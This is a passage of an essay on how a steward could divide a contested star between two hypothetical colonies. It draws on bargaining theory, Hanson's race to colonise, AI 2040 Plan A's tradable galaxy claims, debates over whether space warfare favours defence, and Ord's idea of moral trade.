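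The greatest-total rule depends on a number that nobody can observe. Suppose Near's benefit is $c\sqrt{1-s}$ for some positive number c. Near would make the same choices whatever c was, but the rule would give it a share of c²/4. That is a sixteenth of the star if c is a half, a quarter if c is 1, and the whole star if c is 2. The Nash bargain doesn't depend on c, because c multiplies the whole product and doesn't change which split maximizes it.

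The Nash bargain has other faults. Near gets only a third of the star because it is easier to satisfy, and it would get half if it pretended to be as hard to satisfy as Far. The result also depends on what each colony would get if talks failed. If Far could then seize half the star and Near would get nothing, the bargain would give Far five sixths. So each colony has a reason to spend the years before the talks strengthening its bargaining position. The space governance supplement to *AI 2040 Plan A* raises the same concern about Earth. If people expect resources to be divided by bargaining power, they will compete for that power while superintelligence is arriving, when they should be cooperating to make it safe.

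A steward can remove the temptation to build up threats by deciding what each colony gets if talks fail. If both know they will get half the star, neither gains by threatening the other. They would then keep the equal split unless they had something else to trade, because any other division of the star alone would leave one of them worse off.

### The race to be first

If nobody sets a rule for dividing resources, they go to whoever arrives first. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) examines what happens when colonists spread from star to star and nobody can enforce property rights in systems that are still empty. He finds that settlers may have many different goals, but only those who keep up the highest sustainable average speed stay near the leading edge.

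A small example shows why. Two groups of settlers cross a region where the stars are 10 light-years apart, in ships that travel at half the speed of light, so each hop takes 20 years. The first group spends 100 years making each new world pleasant before it launches again, and the second spends 20. If the distance is d, the ship's speed v and the stop w years, the average speed is

$$\frac{d}{d/v + w}.$$

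So the first group advances at a twelfth of the speed of light and the second, hastier group at a quarter. After 3,000 years the first is 250 light-years out and the second is 750. The frontier fills up with people who hardly stop anywhere, even if nobody fights or changes their mind. Hanson uses the same selection effect to predict which stars colonists choose, how many seeds they launch from each, and how their behaviour changes as space becomes crowded.

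Racing also wastes energy. A ship travelling at 90% of the speed of light reaches the contested star in 33 years, compared with 150 years at 20%, but it needs about 63 times as much energy per kilogram. Travelling at 99% saves another three years but takes almost five times as much energy as travelling at 90%. Both colonies might spend this energy, and only one would get the star. Forethought thinks it "pretty unclear" how large the waste would be, since nobody knows whether settlers could quickly harvest most of a star's energy to speed up their ships. In the worst case, the race would consume much of what the settlers were racing for and would favour those with "locust" values, who care only about acquiring more.

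Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that grabbing unowned resources in space could turn a temporary technological lead into a lasting advantage. If a star system is easy to hold once settled, arriving a year earlier could decide who owns it for a billion years.

Hanson (2008) says in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the mix of personalities at the frontier depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate. In biology, genes cooperate within a body and creatures within a tribe, but there is little coordination on larger scales. A code aboard every ship would be large-scale coordination, and it could stop the race to land first with fairly little effort. If landing first has never given anyone a better claim under that code, neither colony gains by hurrying.

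### Counting heads and counting lineages

Dividing resources per person treats everyone equally at the time of the count. If Near and Far start with equal numbers, each gets half. If both then grow at their usual rates, a recount would give Near 29% after a century, about 1% after 500 years, and about 0.01% after 1,000 years. So if the steward keeps updating the division, nearly everything eventually goes to whichever lineage grows fastest. Near can keep its share only by growing as fast as Far, which it doesn't want to do.

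People can also create new claimants to increase their share. A reader of one proposal for dividing space thought that the process would fail as soon as people started cloning themselves or secretly raising children who shared their aims. The reply was that the rules could count all of a person's clones as one person. That might work for exact copies, but Far's servant minds aren't copies of anybody. If they count, Far can have as many claimants as it has the resources to build.

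An equal share for each lineage protects Near from this, but it looks unfair to people in Far. After 1,000 years, an ordinary person in Near would have over 7,000 times as much as an ordinary person in Far, who never chose to be born into a fast-growing population. The rule also rewards splitting. If Far declares itself to be nine lineages, it gets nine of the ten shares, or 90% of the star. Near would then have to split as well, and lineages would break up only because of how the star is divided.

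The steward can avoid most of this by dividing the resources once, on a date it announces only afterwards, and letting descendants inherit. If Far splits, its parts divide Far's share. If Far chooses to grow, each of its people has less, but other lineages lose nothing. This isn't completely fair to children in Far, but no rule can be fair to them and also leave Near free to stay small. Inheritance also works for real breakups. If half of Far's people left because the other half mistreated them, they should take about half of Far's share with them.

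### Lineages that do not exist yet

If Near and Far divide everything within reach, a lineage founded 500 years later starts with only what it inherits or buys. It's odd to say that the division wronged its people, because they didn't exist at the time, and a different division would probably have led to other people being born instead. But the steward knows now that somebody will be there. Parents who write a will before they finish having children can leave something for "any later child" without knowing who that will be.

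The philosopher John Locke thought that people could fairly take from the common stock if they left "enough, and as good" for others. In space, that condition is easy to meet at first but later becomes impossible. If Far filled one star system and kept growing at 1% a year, it would need a hundred billion systems, roughly a galaxy's worth, after about 2,500 years. Light takes 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so Far would run out of reachable room long before those 2,500 years had passed. No reserve could guarantee every future person as much as people have today, but it could guarantee enough for a decent life, provided that lineages also limit their growth.

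Staged release keeps some resources in reserve. The supplement to *AI 2040 Plan A* suggests possibly distributing 10% of resources now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium. If the waits kept growing tenfold, the last tenth would come out after ten billion years, so someone would eventually have to choose a shorter schedule. The main advantage of staged release is that people can correct mistakes between rounds. If the first round rewarded lineages for splitting, the second could use a different rule.

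Temporary rules may also be easier to agree on. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* recommends that major new institutions lapse unless people reauthorise them. Its example is Intelsat, the US-led project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Intelsat began under interim agreements. Its members started negotiating definitive ones five years later, and those came into force four years after that. Because the first terms were temporary, other countries were more willing to join. Near might likewise accept a third of the star for 500 years but refuse a third for ever.

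Waiting loses very little in the long run. By Olson's formula, leaving a thousand years later shortens the maximum reach of a ship or signal by 1,000 light-years out of 16.6 billion, which reduces the reachable volume by about one part in 5.5 million. Hardship in the meantime matters more. Far is running out of room now, and a large reserve crowds people who exist now to save space for people who don't exist yet.

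The reserve also needs a guard. Without one, the unreleased part of the star goes to the first ship to reach it, which defeats the purpose of releasing it in stages.

### Shares for sale

*AI 2040 Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China slow AI development together and reach superintelligence in 2040, goes into more detail than most proposals. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post by one of the scenario's writers, says the team moved the space material out of the main text because they feared that descriptions of "what type of auction" decides who gets how many galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington. The material is now in the scenario's Epilogue and its space governance supplement.

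Under the Epilogue's plan, people receive claims to a small part of the reachable universe and can sell them. The matter within reach would make about 20 billion galaxies like the Milky Way, so an equal share among eight billion people would be two and a half galaxies. The Epilogue also describes setting aside 10% of resources for people who have behaved altruistically. It expects the wealthy to buy many of the claims, because other people will trade theirs for assets on Earth. It accepts this because even the poorest would be rich by 2026 standards.

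One critic argued in 2026 that this would lock in the inequality of whatever decade advanced AI arrived in. Most luxuries are worth less the more of them you have, but years of life may not be. If usable energy is the ultimate limit on lifespan, somebody with 1,000 galaxies could live about 1,000 times as long as somebody with one. Selling your claim would then mean giving up most of your life, perhaps before you understand what it's worth. Ordinary Russians faced a similar choice in the 1990s, when they received vouchers for shares in state companies. Many sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled much of the economy.

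The critic made two counterproposals. The first is to ban sales, including indirect sales such as thousand-year leases or using a claim as collateral, just as the law forbids people to sell their organs. The supplement considers only a waiting period before people can sell, and calls even that somewhat paternalistic. The second is to allocate the first 1,000 light-years now and leave each further shell of 1,000 light-years to a later competition or civic process. The later shells would be much bigger. The second shell would have seven times the volume of the first, but less than seven times as many stars because the Milky Way is so flat.

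Other readers doubted that so many people would sell, because there may not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority, and some people would keep their galaxies for religious or stranger reasons. Another pointed out that if galaxies sold very cheaply, whoever is in power a thousand years later could declare the auction unfair and reverse it. *On Owning Galaxies* doubts that property rights would survive superintelligence, and attributes the belief that shares in an AI company will one day buy moons to a lack of imagination. A well-meaning steward with the power to enforce a division would remove some of that doubt, but only while it keeps both its good intentions and that power.

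The case against permanent sale is stronger for lineages than for individuals. Somebody who sells their own galaxy bears most of the loss, but if Near's present government sold its half of the star, people born in Near for the next million years would bear it. A ban on sales could, however, leave Near's half unused until Near needs it. Far should be able to use it in the meantime, and a 500-year lease would allow that. But when the lease ended, billions of people from Far might be living there, and the steward would have to evict them or let Near lose what it owns. Leases would work better for things that Far can give up without hardship, such as the star's spare energy.

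### Whether borders would hold

A division of resources is worth little if the stronger lineage can ignore it. In *Space Colonization and Suffering Risks* (2018), Phil Torres argues that distant colonies would end up at war. Settlers would adapt to different places and become different species with different ideologies. No government could keep order between them over such distances, and threats of retaliation would be unreliable because messages would be slow and neighbours would hardly understand each other. Even peaceful colonies would then have a reason to strike first, in case the others did.

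In Nautilus, Torres uses evolutionary biology and international relations theory to conclude that colonising the universe could make humanity's annihilation more likely. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) quotes the original article's claim that every second of delay is "immensely desirable, and the longer the delay, the better". Torres credits Deudney, whose book *Dark Skies* (2020) had not yet been published. Much of Deudney's case concerns the Solar System, where anyone who can steer an asteroid away from a planet can also steer one into it. In *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, Gottlieb (2023) lists Torres's and Deudney's work among the arguments that colonisation risks vast suffering.

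The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied to Torres in 2019 with *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. The paper grants that any discussion of the far future should include the risk of vast suffering, but calls Torres's "Hobbesian picture" of that future "largely flawed and unpersuasive". Ćirković sees a real danger that people will take such arguments too seriously and delay or prevent a flourishing future in space.

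Part of this disagreement is about physics, because Torres's colonies have a reason to strike first only if a first strike would work. The researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025) that it usually wouldn't, at least between civilisations that each control a galaxy. He considers three main weapons.

Lasers give no warning, because the first light to arrive is the attack. But a beam can't change course, and the attacker has to aim it using old observations. An attacker in Andromeda would see the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. It could hit planets and stars, whose paths are predictable, but not billions of small habitats that keep changing their orbits.

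Projectiles travelling at nearly the speed of light can steer towards a target as they approach, and they do enormous damage without explosives. However, the defender can see them coming and needs only to push them slightly off course, since the space around the target is mostly empty.

Invasion fleets have to slow down as they approach, and the defender can see their exhaust for years. They then have to fight with only what they brought, against an enemy that can use all its industry. A few self-replicating machines that slipped through might do better by building up quietly inside the defender's territory, so the defender has to keep looking for them.

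#### Objections to the physics

*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous review of Millidge's essay, lists nine objections but thinks his conclusion probably survives. The most important one concerns lasers. Light spreads out as it travels, and if a mirror of width D focuses light of wavelength λ on a target at distance L, the spot has a radius of about

$$r = \frac{1.22\,\lambda L}{D}.$$

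Millidge describes mirrors about 1,000 kilometres wide that focus light on spots a few hundred kilometres across in another galaxy. The review's formula shows that green light from a mirror of that size would spread over a spot with a radius of 14 million kilometres, about 20 times that of the Sun. However, the review overstates the size of the mirror that the attacker would need, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ metres. Its formula gives about 5 × 10¹⁰ metres for a spot 300 kilometres in radius, which is still a third of the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

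The review also denies that pushing projectiles aside takes little energy. Its example is a projectile of a billion kilograms travelling at 90% of the speed of light, which the defender engages one light-hour away. The defender then has about 4,000 seconds to move it 100 kilometres sideways, which would take around 10²⁰ joules. But the attacker must have used more than 10²⁶ joules to launch it, so the defender still needs only about a millionth as much energy.

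Ships could brake with magnetic sails or light sails instead of rockets, but these would glow too. Spreading out into small habitats doesn't hide a civilisation, because it gives off the same waste heat. Another objection in the review is that Millidge assumes two equally powerful sides, when unequal ones are more likely. This matters for Near and Far because a partition that lets one lineage become far richer also weakens the borders. If attacking takes 100 times the resources that defending does, Near is safe from a rival with ten times its resources but not from one with 1,000 times.

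#### From galaxies to neighbouring stars

Millidge's argument is about galaxies, and Near and Far are 50 light-years apart. Putting that distance into the same calculations makes a large difference:

| | Andromeda to the Milky Way | Near to Far |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the aim when a laser hits | 5 million years | 100 years |
| Radius of the spot from a 1,000 km mirror | 14 million km | 290 km |
| Most warning of a projectile at 90% of light speed | 280,000 years | 5.6 years |
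| Most warning of a fleet at 20% of light speed | 10 million years | 200 years |

So the strongest objection to Millidge's laser doesn't apply at this range, and one colony could burn the other's cities without warning. People on a planet couldn't dodge the beam, but habitats that can manoeuvre would still be fairly safe. A habitat that changed its speed by one metre per second at an unpredictable moment would be millions of kilometres from its expected position a century later.

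The time for talking also shrinks. If Near saw an object leave Far at 90% of the speed of light, it would have less than six years to decide whether the object was a weapon or a ship full of settlers, and asking Far and getting a reply would take a century. Torres describes this kind of fear. It is much weaker if both colonies live in scattered, moving habitats and could hit back after an attack, because striking first then gains little. The local stewards could also inspect each craft at launch and broadcast what it was, and the news would arrive before the craft.

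The borders between Near and Far would probably hold if both prepared for an attack, though much less securely than borders between galaxies. A young colony on one planet would be vulnerable for centuries and would need a steward that could stop attacks from the other end.

### What secure borders protect

The best thing about a well-defended partition is that it lets a lineage live as it likes. If conquest isn't worthwhile, a lineage doesn't have to copy more aggressive neighbours to keep up with them. Near can go on raising children slowly in small households, even though Far grows ten times as fast.

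The same defences also protect cruel lineages. Forethought points out that if space is defence dominant, the rest of the universe may be unable to stop a civilisation that creates astronomical suffering. Partition would also give that civilisation a legal claim to its territory. If the steward divides space among 1,000 lineages and 1% of them turn out to be monstrous, ten lineages will have their own stars, the means to defend them, and victims living inside their borders. Full sovereignty for each lineage would therefore be much too dangerous. The steward can prevent this outcome only by keeping the code's ban on torture in force within every share, with a local steward there to apply it.

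That ban doesn't cover the servant minds. Near can't conquer Far and has no legal right to interfere, but it might still offer Far something in exchange for stopping.

### Paying Far to stop

Toby Ord, in *Moral Trade* (2015), calls this kind of deal moral trade, meaning trade that is possible because people's moral views differ. A vegetarian might agree to give money to a charity her friend cares about if he stops eating meat. Each gives up something that matters less to them than what they get in return, and neither has to change their mind about morality.

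Suppose each colony has half the star, with the same benefits as before. Far would lose as much by giving up servant minds as by losing a tenth of the star, so it wants at least a tenth in return. Giving Far that tenth would lower Near's benefit from 0.71 to 0.63. If ending the practice adds 0.2 to Near's benefit, Near could give up as much as 24% of the star and still gain. Any transfer between 10% and 24% leaves both colonies better off by their own values. A ban on selling shares would forbid this trade, which is a good reason to let lineages transfer at least some of what they own.

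There is a precedent for paying people to stop a grave wrong. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in the 1830s, the government paid the slave owners £20 million, around 40% of its annual spending. The people they had enslaved got nothing, and most had to go on working for their former owners for several more years. Many people find those payments shameful, though the money helped get abolition through Parliament. Near's payment would raise the same discomfort, because the servant minds, like the enslaved people, would have no say in it.

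Payments can also give Far a reason to take up new practices that Near hates, if Far learns that Near pays well to stop them. Ord notes that each side has to trust that the other would have acted differently without the deal. Far might, for example, have been about to give up servant minds anyway. The steward could help by enforcing payments only for practices that began before anyone offered money, and by telling Near what Far was planning.

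#### Cheating across light-years

Forethought illustrates the problem of enforcement with Earl, who lives on Earth, and Andy, who lives in the Andromeda galaxy. Andy wants there to be more hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Earl wants there to be more copies of himself. They agree that Earl will spend some of his resources on hedonium while Andy runs copies of Earl. But computers running hedonium probably look much the same from space as computers running Earl, so Earl can't easily check whether Andy is keeping the agreement.

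Even if he could check, he would learn of any cheating more than two million years after it happened. He'd have been making hedonium all that time, and stopping wouldn't take back what Andy had already gained. Andy's other trading partners might take even longer to learn of the cheating.

Near and Far have the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose Near sends Far useful designs and works of art every year in exchange for Far not making servant minds. If Far secretly starts making them again in year 0, Near can't find out before year 50, and the last designs and art it sent arrive in year 100. Far therefore keeps receiving them for a century after breaking the agreement.

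Whether that tempts Far depends on its patience. Let p be the yearly payment, c the yearly cost to Far of keeping its promise, and T the number of years that payments continue after Far cheats. Suppose Far discounts the future at a rate r a year. Measured against having no deal, honesty is worth (p − c)/r, while cheating is worth p(1 − e^{−rT})/r. Far does better by being honest only if

$$p \ge c\,e^{rT}.$$

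With a discount rate r of 1% and T at 100 years, Near has to pay Far about 2.7 times what stopping costs Far. Between Earth and Andromeda, T is about five million years, and at the same discount rate the multiple has more than 21,000 digits. Even at a discount rate of one millionth a year, Near would have to pay about 150 times the cost.

The colonies can shorten T by keeping the payment closer to Far. If Near pays in energy from the contested star, a steward there could cut Far off 30 years after any cheating, and Near would need to pay only about 1.35 times the cost. Better still, Far's local steward could enforce the contract immediately, as Forethought would let its nightwatchman do for binding agreements of this kind. T would then be close to zero, and Near would need to pay only a little more than the cost.

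The steward could also tell servant minds from other computation by inspecting the machines, which Near can't do through a telescope. But Near would be relying entirely on a steward that has spent centuries among the people it's supposed to be checking. Near should insist on a second steward in Far, with a different design and reporting separately, before giving up any part of the star.
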